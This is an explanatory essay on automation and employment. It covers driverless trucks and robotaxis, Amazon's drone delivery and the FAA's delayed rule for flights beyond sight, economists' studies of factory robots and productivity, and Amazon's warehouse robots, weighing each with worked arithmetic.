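Aurora Innovation began running heavy trucks on public roads with no driver in May 2025. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 its trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles, and it had ten driverless routes across the southern United States. A member of Aurora's roadside assistance team sometimes rides in the back seat, but does not drive or supervise the driving. Paccar, which made the earlier trucks, had asked for an observer in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, and said the request had nothing to do with safety or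 technical problems.

Those miles are too few to prove much about safety. By the formula above, 440,000 miles would not be enough to show that a vehicle had fewer police-reportable crashes than the human drivers in Waymo's cities, even if it had none. Trucks on highways may need even more miles, if people crash less often there than on city streets. Aurora relies instead on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that its trucks are acceptably safe. According to Aurora, an outside firm, Edge Case, reviewed it and found it well structured. A safety case can be a reasonable basis for starting on a few routes, but it depends on engineers having thought of the situations that matter. Waymo's problems in construction zones show that engineers can miss some of them even after far more driving.

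Aurora launched its second generation of trucks in July 2026. The new hardware costs at least 50 percent less and is designed to last a million miles. According to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026), Roush, which installs the hardware, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. That is about 83 trucks a month, and most of the trucks would arrive in 2027. The freight carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500. Aurora owns and operates the trucks for now and expects to let customers own them in 2027.

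Other companies are close behind. Lockridge's magazine, *Heavy Duty Trucking*, reported in September that Kodiak's trucks were driving between Dallas and Houston without the safety observer taking control, and that Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of 2026. Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in the autumn, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

### What has happened to drivers

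Driverless trucks have so far done almost none of the country's trucking. Aurora's trucks drove 440,000 driverless miles over 14 months, or about 377,000 a year, which is the work of about four long-haul drivers who each cover 100,000 miles a year. Even if the 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers averaged only 50,000 miles a year each, they would drive 85 billion miles, and Aurora's share would be about one mile in 225,000, or 0.0004 percent.

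Employment figures from before 2025 cannot show whether driverless trucks replace drivers, because no driverless trucks were in commercial service until that year. The number of heavy-truck drivers grew between 2008 and 2019, but even if it had fallen by half, driverless trucks could not have been the cause. Handel's study likewise shows only that the expected losses had not begun by 2018. The forecasts were wrong about the date, but it is still unknown whether the job losses they predicted will happen.

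Roush's production target gives a rough idea of how many drivers the trucks could replace. A truck that lasts a million miles does as much work as a driver covering 100,000 miles a year does in ten years. If Roush built 1,000 trucks every year and each lasted its full million miles, the fleet would eventually do the work of 10,000 long-haul drivers, or 0.6 percent of heavy-truck drivers. Employers could absorb this without layoffs. If a driving career lasts 35 years, about 49,000 of the 1.7 million drivers leave each year, and Paxton writes that companies already find it hard to hire replacements because the hours are long and qualifying is expensive. To take over even a tenth of the work, manufacturers would have to build about 17,000 such trucks a year. They could do that within a decade if the trucks prove safe and pay for themselves, so today's small numbers offer little reassurance to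 someone starting a career in long-haul driving.

Taxis are further along. A full-time driver who gives two rides an hour for 40 hours a week gives 80 rides, so Waymo's half a million weekly rides equal the work of about 6,250 drivers. Waymo has taken at most that much work from drivers, because some of its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, caught a bus or stayed at home.

Any effect should appear first in California, which accounts for as much as 70 percent of Waymo's rides. On the same assumptions, Waymo's September rides there, concentrated around San Francisco and Los Angeles, equaled the work of about 4,500 full-time drivers. That is enough to affect drivers in those cities but far too little to noticeably change national figures.

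Even local job counts may miss the effect of robotaxis on drivers. Like freelance translators, most ride-hailing drivers work for themselves and choose their own hours, so competition from robotaxis would tend to lengthen waits between passengers and lower hourly earnings before it reduced the number of drivers. The most useful test would compare drivers' hourly earnings in cities with many robotaxis and similar cities without them, before and after the cars arrive. It would have to allow for changes in fares and in the number of drivers, since people who can't earn enough from driving will look for other work. The freeway pauses offer another test. If robotaxis are taking work from drivers, San Francisco drivers should earn a little more on airport trips while Waymo's cars are off the freeway, and a little less when they return.

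## Drone delivery

On 1 December 2013 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and then its chief executive, unveiled an eight-rotor prototype delivery drone on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He said it could deliver a parcel in half an hour to a customer within ten miles of an Amazon warehouse. It could carry up to five pounds, enough for 86 percent of the items Amazon delivered.

Reports differ on how soon he said drone delivery would arrive. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*, reports that he estimated it was at least four or five years away. The aviation news site AVweb reported two to five years, and CBS's own summary, *Amazon unveils futuristic plan*, gave "in as soon as 4-5 years".

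The transcript, CBS News' *Amazon's Jeff Bezos looks to the future* (2013), mostly supports CBS's version. Bezos said he didn't want anyone to think drone delivery was "just around the corner". He said it could not start before 2015, the earliest he expected rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration, and that even this date was probably a little optimistic. When he added, "could it be, you know, four, five years? I think so," he was offering a hopeful guess of 2017 or 2018, not a minimum. He said nothing about jobs, although drones compete with people who deliver parcels.

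### Amazon's programme since 2013

Amazon began delivering household goods by drone in College Station, Texas, in late 2022, according to Daily Hive's *Amazon to use drones to deliver 500 million packages annually by 2030*. That was nine years after Bezos's interview, about twice as long as he had guessed it would take.

Herrera (2026) reports in *Amazon isn’t giving up on Jeff Bezos’ drone deliveries dream* that much of the delay came from certification. The FAA usually judges an aircraft's safety on the assumption that it has a human pilot. Nobody had set standards for drones that deliver to people's gardens, so Amazon had to start from scratch. Former employees told Herrera that Amazon had treated the project as a technical problem and hired too few people who knew how to deal with regulators.

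In 2020 Amazon replaced Gur Kimchi, the founder of its drone project, with David Carbon, a former Boeing executive. Former employees describe a culture clash, after which many of the original staff left. Carbon then had to rebuild the team's expertise in robotics, and the project stalled again.

Amazon's current drone, the MK30, completed 360 hours of certification flights, and the FAA monitored the final outdoor tests at the company's site in Pendleton, Oregon. In late 2024 the FAA allowed Amazon to fly the drone to customers beyond the sight of its operators, and Amazon then began deliveries with it near Phoenix, Arizona. Amazon had already left Lockeford, California, one of its two early test sites, and it later left the other, College Station. Some residents had complained about the drones' buzzing.

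Two Amazon drones hit a crane in Arizona in the autumn of 2025 and caused a fire. On 29 July 2026 another came down in a garden in Darlington, in the north of England, and British accident investigators opened an inquiry. Amazon said the aircraft worked and made contact with an object (Popa, 2026, *Amazon's drone fleet is expanding sixfold in America*). Darlington is Amazon's only drone site outside the United States. In 2023 the company planned to expand drone delivery to Britain and Italy by the end of 2024. British regulators let the Darlington site make at most 100 deliveries a day, on weekdays, in daylight and in fair weather, and its permission expires on 31 December.

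DroneXL's *Drone Delivery Tracker* (2026) lists drone accidents in the United States, but shows seven incidents for Amazon in one part and nine in another. It lists two parachute landings for Amazon's rival Zipline and none for Wing, Alphabet's drone company, though DroneXL has not finished checking Wing's record. No company publishes flight totals for the same periods and places as these lists, so outsiders cannot calculate an accident rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had the same difficulty with every self-driving car company except Waymo.

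### What the drones can and cannot do

Amazon's drones serve customers within about 7.5 miles of a site. A circle of that radius covers 177 square miles, or 56 percent of the area within Bezos's ten-mile radius, so Amazon would need almost twice as many sites to cover the same ground. Josh Lowitz, a market researcher Herrera interviewed, thinks a range of 15 miles would let the company reach rural areas.

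The five-pound limit has not changed since 2013, and parcels must also fit in a large shoebox. Greenawalt (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, reports that more than 60 percent of the items customers buy most often are eligible. Bezos's 86 percent counted deliveries by weight alone, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

An MK30 hovers and drops its parcel from 13 feet. According to Lowitz, it needs ten feet of clear space in every direction. That requirement and tall buildings are two reasons Amazon mostly flies in the suburbs. Amazon has also told regulators that satellite positioning signals get worse at low altitude, where the drone most needs an exact position.

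Wing and Zipline lower parcels on a line instead. The table uses DroneXL's figures, except for Amazon's delivery figures, which come from Greenawalt's announcement on Amazon's behalf.

| | Weight of drone | How the parcel arrives | Deliveries the company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 lb | Dropped from 13 feet | "Hundreds of thousands" in 2026, to August |
| Wing | 14–24 lb | Lowered on a line | Over 1 million worldwide since 2019 |
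| Zipline | 55 lb | Lowered on a line from 300 feet | Over 2.5 million worldwide since 2016 |

Amazon therefore flies 83 pounds of aircraft to deliver at most five pounds of goods. Zipline's newer drone carries eight.

Noise is harder to assess. Amazon says its drones are no louder than an idling delivery van and that each generation has been quieter than the last. But people who live near a site hear every flight, including those to their neighbours. DroneXL also notes that a high whine is more annoying than a low hum of the same measured loudness.

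Cost may matter more than any of these limits. A van driver spreads the cost of a route over a full load of parcels, whereas a drone makes a round trip for each order. Drones make the most sense when a customer wants something within the hour and the alternative is a driver making a special trip. Amazon charges Prime subscribers $2.99 for drone delivery, or nothing on orders of $50 or more, but it subsidises delivery in general, so the price is a poor guide to the cost. In the 2013 interview Bezos said that Amazon had spent five years learning how to make same-day grocery delivery profitable. He didn't discuss whether drone delivery would have the same problem.

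### The missing rule on flights beyond sight

US rules normally require the operator of a small drone to keep it in view, which would make a seven-mile delivery impossible. Companies can apply for individual permission to fly farther. In a 2024 law, Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a general rule for such flights and another 16 months to finalize it. The FAA published its proposal, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025, almost 11 months late.

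The FAA missed another deadline on 7 December 2026, when the final rule that would make long drone flights routine was due. The next morning the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Bezos had thought the rules could arrive in 2015 at the earliest.

The main dispute is over whether drones or aircraft with a pilot on board should give way. Under the proposal, those aircraft would sometimes have to yield to a drone if they were not broadcasting their position electronically. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association objects that drones should have to detect and avoid all aircraft,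 including those not broadcasting. The dispute is partly about money, because either pilots of small planes have to buy transmitters or drone companies have to fit better sensors. Amazon's drones already have a system for detecting other aircraft, so the pilots' version might burden Amazon less than its competitors.

The FAA reopened public comments on this question in January 2026. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and piloted aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions.

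Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects the rule to matter for emergency services and infrastructure inspection as well as deliveries. But the lack of a rule is no longer the main obstacle for the largest delivery companies. By 12 November the FAA had individually approved 36 Amazon sites and 368 launch points for Wing. A general rule would make adding more cheaper and more predictable, and would probably help smaller companies most.

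### How many parcels go by drone

Amazon delivers nearly 20 million parcels a day in the United States by all means, according to the research firm ShipMatrix, whose estimate Herrera cites. The company said on 19 August 2026 that it had delivered hundreds of thousands by drone so far that year. If the number was 500,000, then

**500,000 / (20 million × 231 days) ≈ 0.01 percent**

or about one parcel in 9,000. With 200,000 the share would be 0.004 percent, and with 900,000 it would be 0.02 percent. Amazon's announcement also mentioned more than 70,000 flights, without giving a period. Flights on that scale could have carried 200,000 parcels only if each drone took about three, so the two numbers probably cover different things.

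Wing and Zipline have together made about 3.5 million deliveries, which Amazon's ordinary US network handles in a little over four hours. Neither company gives a separate US total. Zipline's drones have flown 140 million miles, or 56 miles per delivery. That is far more than a suburban round trip, so much of that distance must come from longer flights, such as those of its older fleet in Africa.

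Walmart, the largest US retailer, relies on both companies. Its recent expansion with Wing added seven markets, and it plans to reach more than 40 million Americans by 2027. Betz (2026) reports in *Amazon plans massive expansion of Prime Air drone deliveries* that DoorDash and Uber are also expanding drone delivery. These plans are measured by how many people could order by drone, which is much easier to increase than how many do.

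Carbon told staff in March that the programme would make a million deliveries during 2026, one of Amazon's two targets for the end of the year. At a steady pace, it would have made about 630,000 by 19 August. The figure of "hundreds of thousands" is too vague to show whether it had.

The other target is to serve nearly 500 cities and towns, six times as many as in August, when Amazon operated 11 sites in ten metropolitan areas. DroneXL counted 13 areas in mid-November, and in late November The Nashville Focal's *Amazon Drone Delivery Takes Flight in Metro Nashville* (2026) named 16, including Nashville and Memphis. The sites the FAA has approved would probably be enough to meet the target, since DroneXL expects its list of towns to reach roughly 500 once it adds the areas around those sites. But Amazon would have to open most of them by the end of December. Counting metropolitan areas understates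 the progress, since a single site near Chicago may serve many suburbs. Even so, Amazon looks more likely to miss the target than meet it.

### Couriers and delivery drivers

While drone delivery was delayed, employment at US courier and messenger companies rose from a little over half a million people in 2013 to more than a million by 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll survey. These figures include parcel sorters but exclude the Postal Service and self-employed drivers who deliver from their own cars. Growth largely stopped when the pandemic surge in online orders passed.

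Online shopping was the main cause of the growth in courier jobs. The Census Bureau estimates that it rose from about 6 percent of US retail sales in 2013 to about 16 percent in 2024. Courier companies needed less labour per parcel over these years, but the increase in parcels more than offset the savings.

Online shopping also turned unpaid work into paid work. Someone who drives to a shop, finds the goods and takes them home does for free what a warehouse worker and a courier do for wages. Self-service checkouts moved work in the other direction, from cashiers to customers. Forecasts of delivery jobs based only on what machines can do are therefore unreliable, because the amount of paid delivery work depends heavily on how much of it customers do themselves.

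Drones may end up replacing customers' unpaid driving more often than couriers' work. Amazon argues that each drone delivery saves a car trip to the shop. The company has an interest in this claim because it supports its environmental case, but the claim plausibly explains why someone in a suburb would pay to get baby formula within an hour. When a delivery does replace a customer's car trip, no courier loses work.

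Suppose instead that every drone delivery replaced a paid one. Half a million deliveries over 231 days is about 2,200 a day, which is the work of 11 van drivers who each drop off 200 parcels a day. Drivers who make a special trip for each parcel, at three trips an hour for eight hours, deliver only 24 a day, so the same work would take about 90 of them. Even 90 jobs is less than 0.01 percent of a million, and Amazon has to pay people to load, maintain and supervise the drones.

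Amazon's next long-range forecast is far more ambitious than Bezos's. The company wants drones to deliver 500 million packages worldwide by the end of the decade, which Daily Hive reports as an annual figure. If Amazon makes a million deliveries in 2026, it would have to multiply that number by almost five every year to reach 500 million in 2030. It would also need much busier sites, because the 11 it had in August averaged roughly 200 deliveries a day each, and at that rate 500 million a year would take nearly 7,000 sites.

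If Amazon met its goal of 500 million drone deliveries a year, and all of them were in the United States, drones would carry about 7 percent of the parcels it delivers there now. Drivers who make special trips for urgent orders would be affected first, because that many deliveries would take about 57,000 of them working every day. Van drivers on ordinary routes would be affected much less, since fewer than 7,000 of them could deliver the same number of parcels.

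## Robots in factories and warehouses

Factories have used robots for decades, and by the 2010s they had enough for economists to measure the effect on jobs. Driverless trucks and delivery drones are too new to provide similar evidence.

### How many robots there are

Most researchers use the International Federation of Robotics' definition of an industrial robot. The federation, which is the industry's trade association, counts any automatically controlled machine that people can reprogram for several kinds of work, such as welding, painting and packing. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, explain that this excludes looms, cranes, lifts and conveyor belts, because they have a single purpose or need an operator. Robot counts therefore omit much of what people call factory automation.

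According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the world had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China. American factories installed almost 38,500, which moved the United States past Japan into second place.

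American factories had 393,700 robots in 2024, according to *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2025). They installed 34,200 that year, but the total rose by only about 11,500, or 3 percent, so roughly two out of three new robots replaced old ones. If factories retired as many in 2025, they ended that year with about 410,000.

### Robots and jobs in American local areas

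Comparing factories that bought robots with factories that didn't would show little about the effect on jobs, because a firm that is doing well tends to buy machines and hire people at the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead compared 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They measured how exposed each one was to robots:

**exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)**

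If car makers add 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, an area where car making provides 10 percent of jobs has an exposure of 2, and an area where it provides 1 percent has an exposure of 0.2. If robots reduce employment, employment should fall more in the area with more car workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo used job shares from before the robots arrived so that later changes in local industry could not distort them.

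An industry might also buy robots because of something else that affects its American workers, such as a labour dispute. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots through the same industries in five European countries, which were ahead of the United States in adopting them, to isolate the part of American robot use that came from better technology. The method would still fail if something affected the same industries on both continents and also led them to buy robots. Competition from China is the obvious candidate, but the results held when they controlled for Chinese imports.

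American employers added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, or 120,000 robots. The table shows the estimated effect.

| | Employment rate | Hourly wages | Jobs lost per robot | Total jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an exposed area, compared with an area with no exposure | −0.39 points | −0.77% | about 6 | 756,000 |
| In the country as a whole | −0.2 points | −0.42% | 3.3 | 400,000 |

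The national losses are smaller because robots in one area make cars cheaper for buyers everywhere, and the profits go to shareholders across the country. Buyers and shareholders spend some of the gain, which creates work elsewhere. The local figures come directly from the data, but to get the national ones, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to use an economic model and assume, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts the cost of a task by 30 percent. They acknowledge that this makes the national result less certain, though it changed little when they varied the main assumptions.

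The evidence for the local effect is strong. Between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread widely, the areas that later got the most robots had no unusual trend in jobs or pay. The result did not depend on the car industry, which had 38 percent of all robots. Other equipment and computing had no similar effect on jobs. The losses were concentrated among machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials, and were larger for men than for women. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no group of occupations that gained jobs in the exposed areas.

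Still, 400,000 jobs over 14 years is about 29,000 a year, in a country with well over 100 million workers. At 3.3 jobs lost per robot, the 410,000 robots now in American factories would account for about 1.4 million lost jobs, or 0.8 percent of current employment. With data to 2014, the same method gives only 2.3 jobs per robot, or about 950,000 jobs. Both totals are rough extrapolations, but only a very large error would bring either one near the 47 percent in the popular forecast.

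### Europe and Japan

Other researchers, using similar robot counts, found no loss of total employment. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, raised multifactor productivity and lowered prices. They found no significant effect on total hours worked. *Robots at work boosting productivity without killing jobs*, published by IZA, a labour research institute in Bonn, adds that low-skilled workers lost hours, as did middle-skilled workers to a lesser extent.

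Graetz and Michaels' productivity estimate seems high. According to IZA, robots made up just over 2 percent of capital. With capital's share of income at 40 percent, robots would earn about 0.8 percent of income. The number of robots in the United States and western Europe quadrupled over the 14 years, or grew about 10 percent a year. The standard formula gives a contribution of about 0.008 × 10 = 0.08 points a year, less than a quarter of their figure. Robots would have had to earn far more than an ordinary return to make up the difference. That is possible if early users gained a lot from them, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's model implies a much smaller gain over the whole period, of 0.33 percent in the productivity of industries that trade across areas. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but not different enough to explain the gap.

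In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and three colleagues compared local areas much as Acemoglu and Restrepo did. Robots reduced factory employment there too, but by less than in the United States, and new jobs outside manufacturing in the same areas made up for the losses. Most existing factory workers stayed with their employer, often in a different job, while young people found fewer factory jobs.

Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito studied Japan using robot prices from 1978 to 2017. Some industries benefited more than others because prices fell at different rates for different types of robot, such as welding and assembly robots, and car makers, for example, need more welding than makers of electrical goods do. More surprisingly, the industries and areas that benefited most from falling prices bought more robots and also employed more people. One plausible reason is the scale effect,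 in which lower costs could have won more foreign customers for Japanese manufacturers, who sold much of their output abroad.

### Why the studies disagree

Robots may have had different effects in different countries. For example, German employers and unions often agree to protect current staff. But the studies make different comparisons, so their results would probably differ even if the effects were the same everywhere.

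In Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, manufacturing accounts for only about a third of the jobs lost in an area exposed to robots. Most of the rest disappear from shops, construction and personal services, because people who lose factory work spend less. Comparing areas captures these losses, which a comparison of car making with other industries would mostly miss, but it leaves out the jobs that cheaper cars create across the country.

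Studies of individual firms can go wrong in the other direction. Suppose two firms have 100 workers each. One buys robots, cuts its prices, wins customers and grows to 110 workers, while its competitor shrinks to 70. Comparing the two firms would suggest that robots create jobs, although the industry has lost 20. The reasons for buying robots also matter. Efraim Benmelech and Michal Zator found that firms buy robots when they have trouble finding workers, and employ more people afterwards. Such firms already wanted to grow, so the robots may not have caused the hiring.

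Local studies give the best evidence of how robots affect communities near the factories that use them, and they show significant harm in the United States. They are weaker evidence of the effect on total national employment, which plausibly ranges from a small loss to a small gain.

### Why factory productivity stopped growing

If robots were replacing many factory workers, output per hour in manufacturing should have grown quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that it grew by 0.1 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown by 0.3 percent a year since, though it fell slightly over the latest year. It has risen by about 3 percent in nearly 19 years. It would have risen by 45 percent if it had grown at its average rate since 1987, 2.0 percent a year.

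#### Prices and quality

Part of the problem is measurement. BFI's *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low* (2025), a research summary from the University of Chicago, gives the example of a smartphone that costs $800, the same as five years ago. Today's phone has a better camera and a faster processor, but if the price index does not adjust for these improvements, the statistics show no increase in output per phone.

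In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low* (2026), Atalay, Hortaçsu, Syverson and a colleague looked for errors in measured productivity by comparing price indexes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts more effort into adjusting consumer prices for quality than producer prices, but factory output statistics rely on producer prices. They found that producer and import prices for durable goods rose 2.6 percentage points a year faster than consumer prices for the same kinds of goods, and treated the gap as unmeasured improvement in quality. The parts that manufacturers buy also improve in ways the statistics miss, which offsets some of the correction. After accounting for this, they estimated that measured growth in multifactor productivity was too low by 1.4 points a year in durable goods and 0.35 in nondurable goods.

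The correction is uncertain. BFI's summary of an earlier version gave 1.6 points for durable goods, and the abstract of the American Economic Association's *Explaining the Post-2011 Fall-Off in Manufacturing Productivity Growth in the United States* (2026) gave 2.3. Consumer prices also include shipping and selling costs, so more efficient shops could lower them relative to factory prices.

Even so, factory productivity probably kept growing slowly instead of stopping. The correction does not explain the slowdown, because Atalay and colleagues found that the error was slightly larger before 2009 than after.

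#### Computers and the other industries

The same team traced nearly all measured growth in manufacturing's multifactor productivity since 1987, and nearly all of the later decline in that growth, to computer and electronics makers. An industry's contribution to total productivity growth is its own growth times its share of output. Computers and electronics made up 12.3 percent of manufacturing output in 2000, and the industry's productivity grew 7.4 percent a year from 1997 to 2009, which gives a contribution of about 0.9 percentage points a year. By 2023 its share was 5.5 percent, and its productivity growth since 2009 had averaged 1.2 percent a year, which gives less than 0.1 points. Productivity growth for all manufacturing fell from 1.2 percent a year to slightly below zero, so this industry accounts for most of the change.

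Others find a much broader slowdown. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, separated the four industries that had grown fastest before 2007 from the rest, then split the firms in each set into the largest tenth and the others. Growth in output per hour fell in all four resulting groups, and the slower-growing industries accounted for about 70 percent of the slowdown. Firms were spending more on research, but each increase in spending was followed by a smaller gain in productivity, which supports Bloom and colleagues' view that ideas are getting harder to find.

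Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth* (2026), by Kenneth Ryu and Robert Gordon, who bet against a productivity recovery, examines output per hour. Gordon and Ryu corrected prices using the work of Syverson's team and, for computers, of the Federal Reserve economist David Byrne. They also moved the start of the slump from 2010 to 2005, because excess layoffs in the recession had raised output per hour by 8 percent between 2009 and 2010 and would have distorted the comparison.

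| Growth in manufacturing output per hour, per year | Before | After | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official prices, split at 2010 | 3.3% | −0.3% | 3.6 points |
| Corrected prices, split at 2010 | 4.8% | 0.7% | 4.1 points |
| Corrected prices, split at 2005 | 5.1% | 1.6% | 3.5 points |
| The same, without computers and electronics | 3.5% | 1.0% | 2.5 points |

Growth in output per hour slowed in all 19 industries after 2005, and computers and electronics account for only 29 percent of the slowdown. Output per hour also depends on capital per hour worked, which grew more slowly in many industries where multifactor productivity had never grown much.

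#### Flat output and weak investment

Gordon and Ryu think the slowdown began when output stopped growing. By the official figures, US factories produced no more in 2023 than in 2000, while GDP rose 57 percent. Imports rose from 28 to 45 percent of the value of US manufacturing output over the same years. Gordon and Ryu argue that imports took customers and profits from American factories, leaving them little reason to expand and less money for equipment and research. Growth in real investment fell from 5.0 percent a year in 1987–2005 to 1.0 percent in 2005–2023. In an earlier version, presented in the same American Economic Association session, they attributed 60 percent of the slowdown to weaker capital deepening.

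Manufacturing employment fell by a third between 2000 and 2010, from 17.3 million to 11.5 million. Output per hour kept growing fast in that decade, largely because hours fell quickly while output barely grew. Gordon and Ryu attribute much of this to imports, which closed the least efficient plants and so raised average productivity, although the job and productivity figures alone could be mistaken for the effect of automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo likewise found that Chinese imports reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did.

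The evidence that imports caused the stagnation is suggestive but not conclusive. Across 18 industries, Gordon and Ryu found a correlation of −0.69 between the rise in import share and later growth in output. But they measure import share as imports divided by the sum of imports and domestic production, so it rises when domestic production falls for any other reason, and the periods they compare overlap. The size of the productivity slowdown also doesn't follow imports closely. Annual productivity growth fell by about 6 percentage points in petroleum refining, where imports had only 5 percent of the market, and by about 4 points in clothing, where they had 97 percent. Gordon and Ryu accept that imports are only part of the explanation and also cite environmental rules and a shortage of skilled workers.

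#### Too few robots to matter much

The number of robots per 10,000 American manufacturing workers rose from 176 in 2015 to 307 in 2024. If each robot does the work of three people, as Acemoglu and Restrepo assume, the 131 extra robots did the work of 393 people, or about 4 percent of the workforce. Over nine years, that is about 0.4 percent a year. Gordon and Ryu found that robots made up only 1.1 percent of manufacturers' spending on equipment in 2021. A slowdown of 2.5 to 4 points could easily mask a contribution this small.

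Robots also go mainly to places that already have them. The car industry accounted for a third of installations in 2024, and the leading car factories have already automated most of the simple, repetitive work in their body and paint shops, so more robots there add less than the first ones did.

Gordon and Ryu suggest that a shortage of people who can run robots is holding back American adoption. They point out that China went from 51 robots per 10,000 workers to 567, but the International Federation of Robotics now puts China at 166. China has about 2 million robots, so a figure of 567 would mean it has 35 million factory workers, while 166 would mean 120 million. The lower figure is much more plausible, since over 100 million people work in Chinese manufacturing, and it puts China well behind the United States.

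Having many robots does not guarantee productivity growth either. South Korea has 1,220 robots per 10,000 workers and Germany has 449. Yet according to the OECD's *Productivity patterns across industries*, manufacturing pulled down Germany's productivity growth in 2023–24. Car sales were weak and energy was expensive, which can leave production lines and their robots idle.

### Automation that saves little

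A machine can replace workers without making the economy much richer. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, and their model shows why it is bad for workers. A firm saves money by using a robot only if the robot does the task more cheaply than people do:

**cost saving = 1 − cost of the task with a robot / cost of the task with workers**

Leaving out the effect of higher incomes on how much people want to work, the change in employment depends on

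**productivity effect × cost saving − displacement effect**

A mediocre robot can eliminate more jobs overall than an excellent one. Both take a task away from workers, but the robot that saves more money lowers prices more, which creates more demand for labour elsewhere. This extra demand is the productivity effect. Suppose a task costs $30 an hour with a worker. A robot that does it for $29 saves 3 percent, and one that does it for $10 saves 67 percent. The firm would buy either, but only the $10 robot would lower prices enough to create much work elsewhere.

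Robots may fall into this category partly because about two-thirds of their cost goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain them. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that these specialists are in limited supply, so when demand for robots rises, some of the gain goes to them instead of to customers.

So-so automation does not explain the weak productivity growth in factories, however. If 100 workers make 100 units and robots take over ten of the jobs, the remaining 90 workers and the robots still make 100 units, and output per hour rises by 11 percent even if the robots cost as much as the workers did. So-so automation should therefore raise output per hour while leaving multifactor productivity almost unchanged. Both have been nearly flat in American manufacturing, so it is more likely that factories replaced few workers with robots of any quality.

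### Warehouses

The number of Americans who move freight and stock by hand grew by more than a quarter between 2008 and 2018, although warehouses were expected to be among the next places to lose workers and BLS had projected a slight fall in these jobs. Handel's BLS article suggests that the scale effect can contribute to such growth, because automated warehouses make online shopping cheaper and companies then open more warehouses. Online shopping's share of US retail sales more than doubled between 2013 and 2024, which would have outweighed a halving of the labour needed for each order. Handel adds that the scale effect protects jobs only while online sales keep growing fast enough.

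Amazon is the best-known user of warehouse robots. In 2012 it bought Kiva, a maker of wheeled robots that bring shelves to workers so that people no longer have to walk the aisles. In 2025 it said it had a million robots. That is more than twice the number of industrial robots in all American factories, but most of Amazon's machines are not industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that suppliers shipped 117,000 transport and logistics robots worldwide in 2025, which it counts as service robots. Its factory figures therefore leave out most of the automation in warehouses.

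Amazon's workforce grew from about 88,000 at the end of 2012 to 1.54 million at the end of 2022, even as it added robots, of which it had more than half a million by then. Since then the number of robots has roughly doubled, but the company had about 1.58 million employees in the autumn of 2025. The employee totals include office staff and workers abroad, but not the contractors who deliver most of Amazon's parcels. Amazon had also hired too many people during the pandemic, so robots are not the only reason its workforce nearly stopped growing.

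The New York Times reported in October 2025 that, according to internal documents, Amazon expected robots to let it avoid hiring about 160,000 US workers by 2027 and more than 600,000 by 2033, while selling twice as many products. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. Doubling sales with the same staff in eight or nine years would require output per worker to grow by 8 or 9 percent a year, several times the rate in the US economy as a whole. As with cashiers, the plan would mainly hurt people whom the company would otherwise have hired, rather than its current staff.

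The documents also put the saving at about 30 cents for each item Amazon picks, packs and delivers. On a $25 purchase that is a little over 1 percent, too little to persuade many customers to buy more. Robots may save Amazon billions of dollars in total and still be so-so automation for its workers. Warehouse jobs grew in the 2010s because shoppers were moving online, and further automation with savings this small would do little to speed up that shift.

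## Total employment: the predicted mass unemployment and the record

Cashiers, drivers and warehouse workers can lose their jobs while total employment rises, as long as other employers hire enough people. The boldest forecasters of the 2010s predicted that machines would destroy jobs faster than the rest of the economy could add them. If they were right, national employment and unemployment figures should show it.

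### The forecasts

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued early that technology was destroying jobs. Their 2011 book *Race Against the Machine*, quoted by the economics website Econlib, described the United States as "in the early throes of a Great Restructuring". According to MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013), their main evidence was a chart showing that US productivity and total employment rose together for decades after the Second World War, but that employment fell behind after 2000. They called the gap the "great decoupling" and blamed technology for it. McAfee asked what we would need all the people for once the newest machines were in use.

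Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015) warned of a wider collapse, and its publisher wrote that the result "could well be massive unemployment". Ford reasoned that people who lose their jobs or take pay cuts spend less, so firms sell less and need even fewer workers. In Worrall's 2015 interview with him, *Will the Rise of The Robots Implode the World Economy?*, Ford said the problem was "happening already".

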